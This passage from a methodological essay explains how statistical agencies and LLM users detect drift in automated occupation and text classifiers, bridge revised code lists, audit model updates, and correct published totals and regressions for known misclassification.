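Clerks can do better than the program if they have more information. For "Quebec", for example, coders looked up the rest of the person's answers. Thompson and colleagues suggest using the program's rejected codes to sort the clerks' work, so that one clerk gets all the possible teachers and can concentrate on the details that separate one kind of teacher from another. Langezaal and colleagues cite an experiment in which experts who saw suggested codes with confidence scores had 37.5% less work and produced codes of similar validity. They also warn that an expert could accept a wrong code because an LLM's explanation for it is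 plausible.

The referred cases also have a different mix of categories from the rest. In the example with 60 waiters and 40 food servers, the program referred ten of each, so food servers were 40% of all cases but half of the referred ones. A team without clerks might drop these 20 answers and report that 75% of the people are waiters, when the true share is 60%. If clerks coded all 20 correctly, the reported share would be 70%. The remaining 10-point error comes from codes that the program accepted, which the clerks never see.

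## How do agencies notice that a classifier has stopped working?

A classifier that has passed every test can still start making errors later if people describe their jobs differently, the agency revises its code list, or someone replaces the program or edits its prompt. None of these changes produces an error message, because the program keeps assigning codes.

### When the text changes

An agency can check whether new text resembles old text with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which two thirds of the categories failed when the Census Bureau compared census answers with survey answers. For each category, the test works out, at every score $s$, the share of answers from each source that the program scored at $s$ or less. The result is the largest gap between the two shares:

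$$D = \max_s \left|F_{\text{census}}(s) - F_{\text{survey}}(s)\right|$$

Suppose a category has 150 answers from each source, and 45% of the census answers and 25% of the survey answers score 0.5 or less. $D$ is then at least 0.20. The category fails at the Bureau's 10% level because the threshold for samples of this size is about 0.14.

The test needs no expert codes, so an agency could run it on new answers every month. But a difference in scores doesn't show whether accuracy has risen, fallen or stayed the same. Gillman and Appel had also planned to compare the share of correct codes, but only if the scores were similar.

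The company's industry coder that had looked better on half of its own file than on the 1990 Validation Sample shows how much a change of source can matter. It coded each answer by finding similar ones in a file of coded cases. The table adds two runs in which that file came from the census, all with a target of 85% correct codes:

| Program learned from | Program coded | Coding rate | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
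| Half of the survey file | Other half of the survey file | 52–53% | 90–91% |
| Survey file | 1990 Validation Sample | 42% | 89% |
| 1980 census file | 1990 Validation Sample | 40% | 89% |
| 1980 census file | Survey file | 0.03% | 88% |

After training on the census file, the program coded only 32 of the 116,658 survey answers. Lowering the target to 80% raised this to 1,107, still less than 1%. Training on one half of the census file and testing on the other had given good results, so that test did not reveal the problem.

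The share of correct codes didn't reveal the problem either. The Bureau apparently set the cutoffs from the results of each run, so the program met its target by coding almost nothing. If the Bureau had kept the cutoffs from the census file, the program might have coded many more survey answers and miscoded a lot of them.

Text can also change gradually. France's statistical office, INSEE, trained a model on one year's census answers and tested it on answers from later years. Leroy, Malherbe and colleagues report in *Machine learning for coding occupations in the Census* that its accuracy fell by 4 percentage points in four years. A later model was right for 67–71% of census answers but only about 50% of answers to the French labor force survey. In that survey, 80% of people pick their job title from a list. If the test used only the remaining answers, it consisted of jobs that people couldn't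 find on the list, which may explain part of the gap.

#### Rewording the question

An agency can cause such a change itself by rewording its question. Kononykhina, Kreuter and Schierholz (2025), in *The Impact of Question Framing on the Performance of Automatic Occupation Coding*, asked one group of Germans for their job title and another for the occupational task they mainly perform. They ran the experiment on two separate survey panels, with 775 usable answers in all, and gave the answers to two existing coding programs. The table shows the share that each program coded with enough confidence to need no clerk:

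| Program | Panel | Asked for task | Asked for job title |
|---|---|---|---|
| OccuCoDe | Forsa | 40% | 48% |
| OccuCoDe | Bilendi | 39% | 46% |
| CASCOT | Forsa | 30% | 31% |
| CASCOT | Bilendi | 33% | 34% |

None of the four differences is statistically significant. But with the two panels combined, the gap for OccuCoDe is about 7 points, roughly twice its standard error, so the effect may well be real. CASCOT's results hardly changed, which suggests that the same rewording can affect one program and not another.

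Over 80% of people gave a job title whichever question they saw, but the question about tasks drew vague titles, such as "site manager", more often. If vague answers come mostly from certain occupations, a new question could move cases out of those occupations without changing overall accuracy much.

Half of the people saw a sample answer to a follow-up question about their duties, in which a teacher describes a working day, and they wrote longer answers than the others. Twelve people with non-managerial titles, such as a geriatric nurse, wrote that they managed staff or a unit, and eight of them had seen the sample answer. The numbers are too small to prove that the sample answer had an effect, but a program that reads the duties line could code such people as managers.

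A prompted LLM hasn't learned from one particular file, so it may cope better with new wording. But the team wrote the label definitions and examples in response to the texts it had at the time. If a company moves its complaints from email to a form with a 200-character limit, the team could compare the LLM's scores for each label before and after the move. Token probabilities would suit this comparison better than stated confidence, since the comparison works poorly when half of the texts have the same score.

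### When the code list changes

When an agency splits or merges categories, old and new totals are no longer comparable. For the 2018 US list, the Census Bureau deleted 125 occupation codes and added 155. If an old code moved entirely into a new one, users can relabel the old data. If it split into several, the Bureau uses dual coding, which it calls "bridgecoding". It takes answers that already have the old code and codes them again under the new list. The share of those answers that goes to each new code is the conversion rate.

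For the 2018 list, the Bureau recoded about 2 million cases from the 2014–2017 surveys, which covered 56 old occupation codes. One of them was psychologists, which had split into three. Beckhusen shows how to use the rates on the 113,284 people who worked full-time, year-round as psychologists in 2010:

| New occupation | Conversion rate | 2010 total, converted | 2018 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical and counseling psychologists | 0.159 | 18,023 | 15,902 |
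| School psychologists | 0.205 | 23,212 | 29,534 |
| Other psychologists | 0.636 | 72,049 | 86,636 |

The rise in school psychologists is larger than the margin of error, while the fall in clinical and counseling psychologists is not.

A new occupation can also draw on several old ones, and then the converted parts are added up:

$$\hat{N}_{\text{new}} = \sum_{\text{old}} r_{\text{old}\to\text{new}}\, N_{\text{old}}$$

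$N_{\text{old}}$ is the total for an old code and $r$ is the share of it that moves to the new one. Project management specialists had no code before 2018. Their converted total for 2015 is about 535,000, of whom 515,000 came from "managers, all other". The 2018 total was 647,000. Without the conversion, the occupation would seem not to have existed before 2018, and the leftover category for managers would seem to have lost half a million people.

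The rates reflect how coders classify people's answers, which may differ from the jobs people do. In Beckhusen's hypothetical example, coders assign someone who writes only "psychologist" to "other psychologists", so the 64% in that category probably includes many clinical psychologists who left out the word "clinical". This does little harm to comparisons between years, as long as people keep writing the same kinds of answers and coders keep treating them the same way.

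The rates also assume that the mix within the old code stays the same. The Bureau calculated them from 2014–2017 data, so if project managers were a smaller share of "managers, all other" in 2010, the 14% rate would overstate their number that year. Beckhusen provides separate rates by sex and education, which help when the workforce changes in those respects. Among psychologists with advanced degrees, 24% of women were coded as school psychologists under the new list, compared with 14% of men.

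The Bureau's autocoder did the dual coding first, and clerks coded the rest. According to Beckhusen, the autocoder coded 39% of the occupation cases. A table in the same paper gives 39% as the clerks' share, but the autocoder's usual coding rate, about 41%, fits the first version better. The Bureau dropped any case in which the autocoder chose a code that wasn't a permitted successor to the old one. This keeps ordinary coding errors out of the conversion rates, but it also removes cases in which the old code may have been wrong.

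The General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, handled an earlier revision differently. Its *1970 and 1980 Occupational Codes Compared* describes how, in 1988, one coder gave every job a code from the 1970 list and two others independently gave it a code from the 1980 list. The comparison therefore includes ordinary disagreement between coders, and the two sets of codes would have differed for many people even if the lists had been identical.

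France's 2020 revision of its occupation codes cut the number of detailed occupations from 486 to 316. The old coding program had an index of about 100,000 job descriptions and a decision tree with more than 17,000 nodes. INSEE decided to train a new model instead of adapting the old program. Annotators labeled about 120,000 census answers with the new codes. Two people coded each answer independently, and a third settled disagreements. The labeling took the equivalent of 55 full-time workers for three months.

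The French campaign was meant to train and test the new model, not to calculate conversion rates. For comparisons over time, INSEE relied on the two broadest levels of the list, with 6 and 31 groups, which it left unchanged. Leroy and colleagues also suggest recoding all the answers from a five-year census cycle with the latest model, so that the same model codes the whole period.

Dual coding takes little work with an LLM. A team that splits "billing" into "wrong charge" and "refund" can run the old and new prompts on the same few thousand texts and tabulate the results. The sample should include texts from every label, not just "billing". The Bureau's clerks could choose only among the permitted new codes, but an LLM with a new list might also move texts from "delivery" to "refund".

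### When the coder changes

A new coder can change a published total even if the answers and the list of codes stay the same. In September 2025, the Census Bureau warned users in *Changes in the Occupation Estimates of Office and Administrative Support Workers* that the total for code 5940, the leftover category for office workers, had risen in the 2024 data. Analysts compared the written answers from 2023 and 2024 and found that a planned change in coding procedures had put answers into this category that would previously have gone to several other occupations. The Bureau concluded that the rise was probably not a real change in the workforce. It corrected the procedures, but the problem continued into the first months of 2025.

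The Bureau's LLM autocoder came into use only in late 2025, so it didn't cause the excess of 5940s. But Beckhusen and colleagues trained it on answers that clerks had coded in 2024, and if those codes contained the excess, the model could have learned to assign 5940 too often. Additional training on 2023 cases and "problematic" cases may have corrected this.

To tell whether a count changed because of the coder or because of the workforce, an agency has to run the old and new coders on the same answers. Suppose the old coder counts 20,000 electricians in the 2025 answers and the new one counts 20,800. If the agency publishes the old coder's 20,000 for 2025 and the new coder's 21,000 for 2026, about 800 of the 1,000 additional electricians come from the switch.

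The comparison should cover the whole process, including the clerks, because the LLM autocoder now codes many answers that used to go to them. The Bureau could take a sample of perhaps 50,000 answers, have the old and new programs each code what they normally would, and have clerks code the rest each time. The difference between an occupation's two final totals would show how much the switch had changed its count.

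### Regular checks

Agencies also check their coders during production, because some changes are unplanned. The coding rate is one of the easiest signs of trouble to monitor. According to Thompson and colleagues, the Census Bureau kept the cutoffs of its 2012 autocoder fixed and let the coding rate vary. Beckhusen reports that the rate was about 52% for industry and 41% for occupation in 2018 and had been steady since 2013. A sudden drop would have suggested that new answers no longer resembled those used to build the program. A steady rate is less informative, because a program can assign wrong codes with high confidence.

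#### Monthly samples

Thompson and colleagues therefore also designed a quality check. Each month, clerks code a sample of the autocoder's cases with the same care as the experts who helped set the cutoffs. The sample covers every industry and occupation that the autocoder assigned, but it concentrates on codes where the autocoder and the clerks often disagree. The team compares each code's disagreement rate with its baseline from the original test file. If the rate stays well above the baseline, the team reviews the cases and corrects or adds dictionary entries.

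Waiting for a consistently high disagreement rate makes sense because the monthly sample for one code is small. Suppose clerks check 20 cases of a code each month, the baseline disagreement rate is 10%, and the team investigates if the clerks disagree with the classifier on five or more. If the true rate is still 10%, the team will have a false alarm in about 4% of months. If it has risen to 25%, the team will catch the problem in a given month only 59% of the time. If the team instead pools three months, or 60 cases, and investigates at 11 or more disagreements, it will catch the problem 91% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 3%.

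Checking 20 cases for each of 570 occupations would mean 11,400 cases a month, which is why the Bureau concentrates on weak codes. But this means the Bureau will take longer to notice when a previously good code goes wrong. Because the Bureau samples by assigned code, any nurses the program misses will appear only among cases assigned to other occupations.

#### Cases kept back for people

The BLS recommends something similar. Measure advises agencies to "hold back a sample of cases and continually reassess". Without such a sample, people see only the cases that are difficult for the program, and the agency has no current evidence about the easy ones. The sample becomes more important as automation increases. To estimate an error rate of about 5% to within 2 percentage points, an agency would need to hold back about 450 cases, and many more to estimate error rates for individual occupations.

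Both methods carry over easily to LLMs. A team that uses an LLM to sort 100,000 complaints a month into 12 categories could have people label 30 new complaints from each category, or 360 a month, without seeing the LLM's choice.

#### Master sets

A master set is a collection of cases whose correct codes are already known. Statistical agencies have used master sets to train clerks and to decide who was ready for production. They can also test clerks on the set during production to see whether anyone's work is getting worse. Lyberg notes that the easiest way to build a master set is from an earlier survey, but then the cases may not resemble current work. Sweden built one for its 1970 census and found it most useful for two weeks of training before the coders started.

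The Census Bureau did much the same with AIOCS. Experts kept files of test cases with correct codes, ran the program on them, reviewed the results, and updated the phrase database, repeating this until the program was good enough. They sometimes also revised the codes they had marked as correct. This is a good way to find mistakes, but the final score on those files will overstate the program's accuracy.

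Retesting clerks on a master set can reveal that their coding has gotten worse, because clerks can get tired or forget rules. Rerunning an unchanged conventional autocoder on the same set shows nothing new, even if the incoming answers have changed completely. Retesting can be useful for an LLM from a commercial vendor, because the vendor may have changed the model or the way it runs even if the team has changed nothing.

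LLM users need to measure accuracy on both a fixed set of texts and new samples. If accuracy falls on the fixed set, the model or prompt has probably changed. If it falls only on new texts, the texts have probably changed.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends a fixed set of this kind, which it calls an audit set. Researchers choose a representative sample at the start, freeze it, and store a digital fingerprint of the file so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. In the paper's example log, the LLM's agreement with human coders (kappa) is 0.61 in August 2025 and 0.58 after a model update in October, which is still a pass. In November, after a change in numerical precision, it falls to 0.53, which triggers a warning.

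A single kappa, like overall accuracy, can hide a problem in one label, so a set with the same number of texts for each label would be better than a representative one.

### New versions of an LLM

Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, provides strong evidence of how much a model update can change results. The task was peer review rather than sorting texts by topic. Guo gave 20 LLMs the same 24 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with the same instructions. Each model rated the papers from 1 to 4, and a rating of 3 or 4 counted as favoring acceptance. The table shows the results for successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus:

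| Reviewer | Share of papers rated 3 or 4 |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 82% |
| Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Opus 5 | 17% |
| Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 12% |
| Human reviewers | 31% |

Google's Gemini models changed by a similar amount, from 79% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 8% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. OpenAI's models stayed between 0% and 29% in every generation.

Between Opus 4.6 and 5.5, the share of 183 randomly chosen submissions favored for acceptance fell by 52 percentage points. No paper moved the other way, so the gross and net difference rates are the same size. Random variation can't explain the drop, since rerunning either version on the 24 papers changed the verdict on only one.

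The two versions still ranked papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on another 57 papers, although the shares favoring acceptance differed by 44 points. Much of the change was therefore in strictness. Guo tried to fix this by telling the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted, but Opus 5.5 stayed at 12% and Opus 4.6 rose to 92%. Guo concludes that users must recheck any score threshold against human decisions for each version.

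Labels such as "hostile" or "urgent" also require the model to decide how much hostility or urgency is enough, so they could shift in the same way. Labels for whether a complaint is about delivery or billing would probably shift less, because they require less of this judgment.

Newer versions are not always more accurate either. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared successive versions of several LLMs at grading essays. How strictly the models graded changed in all five comparisons, as the researchers expected. Agreement with human graders usually changed too, though they had expected it to stay about the same. It rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by a larger amount from 4.5 to 4.6. Because the direction varied even within one model family, users can't predict the effect of the next update from the last one.

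Some changes affect only certain kinds of input. In a small manual test of Claude models on programming tasks, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that database and login functions stayed stable across versions, while tasks that required a structured output format often broke. One function passed all its tests with Sonnet 4 and failed one of them the next day. The researchers suspect a silent change by the vendor, though random variation could also explain a single failure. A classifier that breaks format may leave some texts without a label, and if these are mostly one kind of text, one category loses cases.

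A team should at least record which model version and prompt produced each label, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends. Editing the prompt also changes the coder, so it calls for the same comparison of old and new labels.

Many vendors let users keep a specific version for a while, but Anthropic released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026, and vendors eventually retire old models. The team has to run the old and new versions on the same texts before the vendor retires the old one. Afterwards, it can recode its old texts with the new model, but it can't see how the old model would have labeled the new texts. The Census Bureau avoids this problem because its autocoder uses Llama, whose weights the Bureau can store and run for as long as it likes.

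## Can statistics be corrected for known classification errors?

Once an agency has measured how its classifier confuses categories, it can correct the published totals without recoding individual cases. Statisticians have studied such corrections since at least 1954 (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2021, *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms*). Much of the recent work comes from Statistics Netherlands, where researchers have studied classifiers for material such as police reports and aerial photographs of rooftops.

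### Inverting the confusion matrix

In the four-category example, 900 of the 10,000 texts belong in category C, but Classifier 1 gives code C to 600. It codes two thirds of the C texts correctly and never gives code C to any other text. An agency that has learned this error pattern from an audit (a sample that experts have also coded) can divide 600 by two thirds to get the correct count of 900.

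Code B is harder, because it contains texts from all four categories. But each coded total is a sum of contributions from the true categories, so the agency can write one equation per code, with the true totals $T$ as the unknowns:

$$\begin{aligned}
5{,}980 &= 0.987\,T_A + 0.020\,T_B\\
3{,}380 &= 0.013\,T_A + 0.980\,T_B + 0.333\,T_C + 0.600\,T_D\\
600 &= 0.667\,T_C\\
40 &= 0.400\,T_D
\end{aligned}$$

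The last two equations give 900 for C and 100 for D. These categories account for 300 + 60 texts in code B, which leaves two equations for A and B. Solving them gives 6,000 for A and 3,000 for B, so all four totals are right.

In matrix form, let $P$ be the confusion matrix with each row divided by its total, $\mathbf{t}$ the true shares and $\mathbf{c}$ the coded shares. Then

$$\mathbf{c} = P^{\top}\mathbf{t} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbf{t} = (P^{\top})^{-1}\mathbf{c}$$

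For a single category there is a shortcut. With $\theta$ and $\phi$ again as the chances that the classifier wrongly leaves a case out of the category or wrongly puts one in, the true share is

$$\pi = \frac{c - \phi}{1 - \theta - \phi}$$

When C doubled to 18% of all texts, Classifier 2 assigned 16.6% of texts to C. The formula uses the classifier's error rates of 13.9% and 1.4% to correct this figure to 18%.

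When the formula is used to compare two years, $\phi$ cancels because it is the same in both, so the coded change is the true change multiplied by $1-\theta-\phi$. Scholtus and van Delden (2020), in *On the accuracy of estimators based on a binary classifier*, discuss a program that searched Dutch police reports for cybercrime. It recognized 133 of 168 known cyber-related reports, or 79%. They suppose that it flags 10% of reports in one year and 15% in the next. If it also wrongly flagged 2% of the other reports (an invented figure), the true shares would be 10.4% and 16.9%, a rise of 6.5 points instead of 5.

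The 79% comes from only 168 reports, so its standard error is about 3 points. The corrected rise would be 7 points if the true figure were 73%, and 6 points if it were 85%. The uncertainty that the correction adds is smaller here than the error it removes.

### Reweighting by precision

An agency can also audit each code and ask where its cases really belong. Of the 3,380 texts that Classifier 1 coded B, 87.0% belong to B, 8.9% to C, 2.4% to A and 1.8% to D. The agency then shares out the coded total in these proportions. C gets all 600 texts from its own code and 8.9% of code B, which is 300 texts, so its corrected total is again 900. With $w_{ij}$ as the share of code $j$ that truly belongs to category $i$, the formula is

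$$t_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,c_j$$

The earlier check of 150 texts per assigned label worked this way, so LLM users can do such an audit without knowing the true categories in advance.

Both methods give the right totals for the year of the audit. But suppose that C then doubles to 1,800 and A falls to 5,100, while the classifier treats the texts in each true category exactly as before:

| | A | B | C | D |
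|---|---|---|---|---|
| True total | 5,100 | 3,000 | 1,800 | 100 |
| Coded total | 5,092 | 3,668 | 1,200 | 40 |
| Corrected by inversion | 5,100 | 3,000 | 1,800 | 100 |
| Corrected with old precision weights | 5,128 | 3,242 | 1,526 | 105 |

Inversion still works because the error rates it uses haven't changed. The precision weights are out of date. They assign 8.9% of the texts coded B to C, but the number of C texts has doubled, so they now make up 16.4% of the texts coded B.

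Meertens and colleagues derived the size of this bias for a classifier with two categories. Let $\alpha$ be the category's share at the time of the audit, $\beta$ its coded share at that time, and $\delta$ the change in the true share since. The classifier correctly codes a share $r$ of the category's cases and a share $s$ of all other cases. Apart from very small terms,

$$\text{bias} = -\delta\,\frac{\alpha r(1-r) + (1-\alpha)s(1-s)}{\beta(1-\beta)}$$

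For C, $r$ is two thirds and $s$ is 1, so the fraction is 0.35, and the old weights miss 35% of any change. In the table they miss only 274 of the 900 additional texts, or 30%, because the formula treats A, B and D as one category. A larger audit wouldn't reduce this error, since the audit's size doesn't appear in the formula. Even if a classifier classifies 90% of cases correctly in each category, the old weights miss at least 36% of a change.

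#### Which assumption to trust

Inversion assumes the classifier's error rates within each true category stay the same. Meertens and colleagues think this is reasonable when the category causes the text, as a disease causes symptoms or a writer's mood affects their choice of words. Occupation coding seems to fit, because a person's job largely determines how they describe it.

The assumption fails if an agency rewords its question or replaces its model. Suppose C still has 900 texts, but shorter answers lower the classifier's recall for C from 67% to 50%. The classifier then codes only 450 texts as C. Inversion with the old matrix returns 675, and the old precision weights return about 763. Both corrections would show a decline that never happened. The agency therefore needs a new audit after such a change.

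When the audit is a random sample of the same texts that the agency wants to count, precision reweighting is the better method. Kloos, Meertens and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Correction Methods to Reduce Misclassification Bias*, proved that its expected squared error is then lower than that of inversion, as long as the audit isn't tiny. They also calculated the typical error of five methods for a population of 300,000 cases and an audit of 1,000. In the first setting, the category contains half of all cases and the classifier is poor, with 70% of cases right inside the category and 60% outside. In the second, the category contains 98% of cases and the classifier is right for 97% inside and 94% outside. The errors are in percentage points:

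| Method | Poor classifier, 50% category | Good classifier, 98% category |
|---|---|---|
| Human codes for the 1,000 audit cases only | 1.6 | 0.44 |
| Coded share, no correction | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Coded share minus an estimate of its bias | 3.8 | 0.63 |
| Inversion | 5.0 | 0.60 |
| Precision reweighting | 1.5 | 0.36 |

The good classifier miscodes about 3% of cases, but its uncorrected estimate of the large category's share is almost 3 points too low because nearly all of its errors move cases out of that category. Inversion does worse in both settings than using only the 1,000 human codes. Subtracting the estimated bias works badly with the poor classifier because the bias is calculated from the coded share, which is itself wrong.

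For Classifier 1 and a random audit of 1,000 texts, the typical error in C's total would be about 90 with the human codes alone, 67 with inversion and 54 with precision reweighting. Precision reweighting quickly loses this advantage if the agency keeps using an old audit. By the formulas of Meertens and colleagues, inversion would be more accurate once C's share had risen from 9% to a little under 11%. They advise against using old precision weights for time series. However, the old weights can still be more accurate than inversion for a rare category with a small audit and a poor classifier, because inversion is then very noisy.

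#### Why inversion is unstable

Inversion divides by estimated error rates, and small audits estimate these badly. A random audit of 1,000 texts contains only about ten from D. If the classifier labels four of them correctly, the corrected total is 40 ÷ 0.4, or 100. If it labels two correctly, the total is 200. The chance of two or fewer correct labels is about one in six, and with none, the correction would divide by zero and give no total.

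A larger audit is less help if the classifier can hardly tell two categories apart. Suppose that it gives the code for waiters to 55% of waiters and to 45% of food servers, and that half of all cases receive this code. The share of waiters is then

$$\frac{0.50 - 0.45}{0.55 - 0.45} = 50\%$$

If the audit measures 51% instead of 45% for food servers, which can easily happen with 100 audited food servers, the same formula gives −25%. Statisticians call a matrix this sensitive to small errors near-singular. A matrix is fully singular if, for example, a program never assigns the taxi driver code and codes every taxi driver as a truck driver. Inversion then cannot recover the number of taxi drivers, because the coded totals contain no information about it. Precision reweighting still can, because an audit of the truck driver code would find the taxi drivers.

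Estimates below 0% or above 100% are at least easy to recognize as wrong. *A Bayesian Approach for Accurate Classification-Based Aggregates* (2019) presents a correction that restricts the estimates in advance, and tests it on the total turnover of webshops. With 50 audited cases, this correction was much more accurate than similar methods without restrictions. With 2,000, all the methods were about equally accurate and far better than no correction.

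A full error matrix for 570 occupation codes has 324,900 cells, too many for any realistic audit to fill. In *Accuracy of Mixed-Source Statistics as Affected by Classification Errors*, van Delden, Scholtus and Burger (2016) combined an audit with changes in the business register and expert judgment to estimate error rates for industry codes in the car trade. They then used a bootstrap, which draws many artificial samples, to see how much the errors would distort estimates of turnover. Manually correcting more of the individual codes made the estimates for some industries less accurate, presumably because the corrections removed errors in one direction that had been offsetting errors in the other.

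### Correcting with a random human-coded sample

One correction needs no assumption about how the classifier makes its mistakes. A team lets the classifier label all $N$ texts, draws $n$ of them at random, and has people code these independently. For category C, let $f_i$ be 1 if the classifier gave text $i$ the code C and 0 if not, and let $y_i$ be the same for the human code. The difference estimator of C's share is

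$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{sample}} (y_j - f_j)$$

The first term is the coded share, and the second estimates how far off it is. With Classifier 1, the coded share is 6%. A random sample of 500 texts would contain about 45 from C, and the classifier would code 30 of those as C. The correction is therefore 15/500, or 3%, and the corrected share is 9%.

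The estimator is unbiased because a random sample has, on average, the same mean as the whole file. The expected value of the second term is therefore the mean of $y_i - f_i$ over all $N$ texts, and when one adds the mean of $f_i$, every $f_i$ cancels:

$$E[\hat\theta] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - f_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

Nothing in this argument depends on how good the labels are. It would hold if the classifier labeled texts by their length.

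The quality of the labels does affect how precise the result is. Apart from its sign, the correction is an estimate of the net difference rate, and its variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\text{GDR} - \text{NDR}^2}{n}$$

The net error therefore determines the size of the correction, and the gross error determines its uncertainty. For C under Classifier 1, the standard error with 500 human-coded texts is 76 texts out of 10,000. With the human codes alone, it would be 128, and people would have to code about 1,400 texts to match the combined method.

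When a category is rare and the classifier is poor, combining the classifier's codes with human codes can give a worse estimate than the human codes alone. If Classifier 1 also gave code D to 1% of the texts from other categories, the standard error for D would be 56 texts with the correction and 44 with the human codes alone. One solution is to multiply each $f$ in the formula by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$ because the $f$'s still cancel, and a $\lambda$ close to 0 makes the estimate depend almost entirely on the human codes.

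Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published in 2023, extends the idea to other statistics, such as regression coefficients. It first calculates the statistic from the machine's predictions, then removes the bias with a "rectifier" estimated from the labeled data (*Local Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2024). For a mean, this method is the difference estimator. Later versions handle several predictors or many tasks at once (*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, 2026).

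#### Unequal samples

Egami and colleagues introduced a related method, design-based supervised learning, in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023). The team can check some texts more often than others, as long as it knows each text's chance $p_i$ of being chosen and no chance is zero. It then replaces every label with a corrected value:

$$\tilde y_i = f_i + \frac{R_i}{p_i}\,(y_i - f_i)$$

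$R_i$ is 1 if a person coded text $i$ and 0 if not. Since $R_i$ equals 1 with probability $p_i$, the average of $R_i/p_i$ is 1 and the average of $\tilde y_i$ is $y_i$.

Suppose a team suspects that the classifier has coded some C texts as B, so it checks one in ten of the texts coded B and one in fifty of the others, about 470 in all. When a person finds a C text that the classifier coded B, its corrected value for C is 10, because it represents ten such texts. This design reduces the standard error of C's total from 76 to about 52, with slightly less human work than the random sample of 500. A's total becomes a little less certain, because the team checks fewer texts coded A.

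Researchers can use the $\tilde y_i$ in a regression in place of the human codes. A more elaborate version trains a model on the human-coded texts to improve the predictions, and keeps the texts the model learns from separate from those it corrects. A team that revises its prompt on the same 500 texts it uses for the correction loses this separation, and its correction will be too small.

The guarantee also requires that the sample come from the texts the team wants to count. If C doubled and the team added the old correction of 3% to the new coded share of 12%, it would report 1,500 texts instead of the correct 1,800, a larger error than the old precision weights would give.

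### What uncorrected labels do to regressions

Researchers often use LLM labels to compare groups, and the effect of the errors depends on whether both groups have the same error rates. If they do, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by $1-\theta-\phi$, as with a change over time, so researchers may miss a real effect. If the rates differ, the classifier can produce a difference where none exists. Suppose two parties each devote 20% of their manifesto to the economy, and a classifier recognizes 90% of these sentences for one party but only 60% for the other. In 1,000 sentences from each, it finds 180 and 120. By a standard test, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 5,000 samples if the classifier were equally accurate for both parties. With more sentences, the false difference would be even more statistically significant.

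In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often such errors change a conclusion. They collected 37 labeling tasks from 21 datasets, on topics such as political ideology, hate speech and misinformation. They had 18 LLMs label the texts with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses of the form "this label is more common in group X than in group Y". For each hypothesis, they ran one logistic regression with the human labels and others with the LLM labels, and checked whether the results agreed on statistical significance and direction.

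The table shows three of the 18 models and a run with random labels. The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a significant difference in the human labels:

| Labels from | Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | False effect found | Real effect missed | Effect reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
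| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

Random labels rarely produce a false effect, because their errors are unrelated to the groups. LLM labels did so about three times as often, which suggests that many of their errors were systematic. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated effect size was off by about 40% on average.

High accuracy reduced the risk of wrong conclusions but didn't remove it. On one task, labels with an F1 score of 96% still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. The wording of the prompt mattered little on average, but a researcher who tried every model and prompt could have found a significant effect for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. A researcher who tried only the seven best models could still have found one for about 70%.

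These numbers probably overstate the practical problem somewhat. The human labels come from a limited sample, and a $p$-value that moves from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as a wrong conclusion. Risk was highest for such borderline results, at close to 70% for false effects. Baumann and colleagues report, however, that their estimates stayed largely stable when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results. The models tested were also much weaker than today's, and risk fell as general ability rose, although the gains shrank among the larger models.

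Baumann and colleagues also tested design-based supervised learning and a similar method, confidence-driven inference, which sends more of the LLM's low-confidence labels to people. Replacing some LLM labels with human ones left the rate of false effects at 30–38%. Confidence-driven inference brought it down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it considerably. But the corrected regressions missed real effects more often, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using those alone led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time and did better on average than any method that used the LLM. This fits the variance formula, since labels from a classifier that makes many errors add little information, even after correction.

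Another approach is to model the classification errors and the regression together. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) tested several corrections on simulated data and recommends one of this type. It works only if the error model is right, for example about whether errors differ between groups, so the paper suggests comparing the result with a second correction method.

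#### Scores for exposure to AI

Economists face the same problem when they use LLMs to estimate which occupations AI will affect. They usually give an LLM a rubric and ask it to label the tasks in the O*NET job database by how exposed they are to AI, then average the labels for each occupation and relate the averages to wages or employment. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, applied the most common rubric to the same tasks with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Mean exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 across the models, which agreed on only 57–73% of task labels.

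Yin and colleagues then used the scores in a difference-in-differences regression, which compares how outcomes changed over time for more and less exposed workers. For individuals, the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold depending on the model. For counties, it went from a significant negative effect to an insignificant positive one.

If one LLM simply gave every task a higher score than another, the estimate for counties would keep its sign. Adding a constant to all scores doesn't change the slope of a regression, and stretching the scale only rescales the slope. A change of sign therefore suggests that the LLMs ranked the counties differently. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that the models' rankings of jobs barely correlated. For example, Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower.

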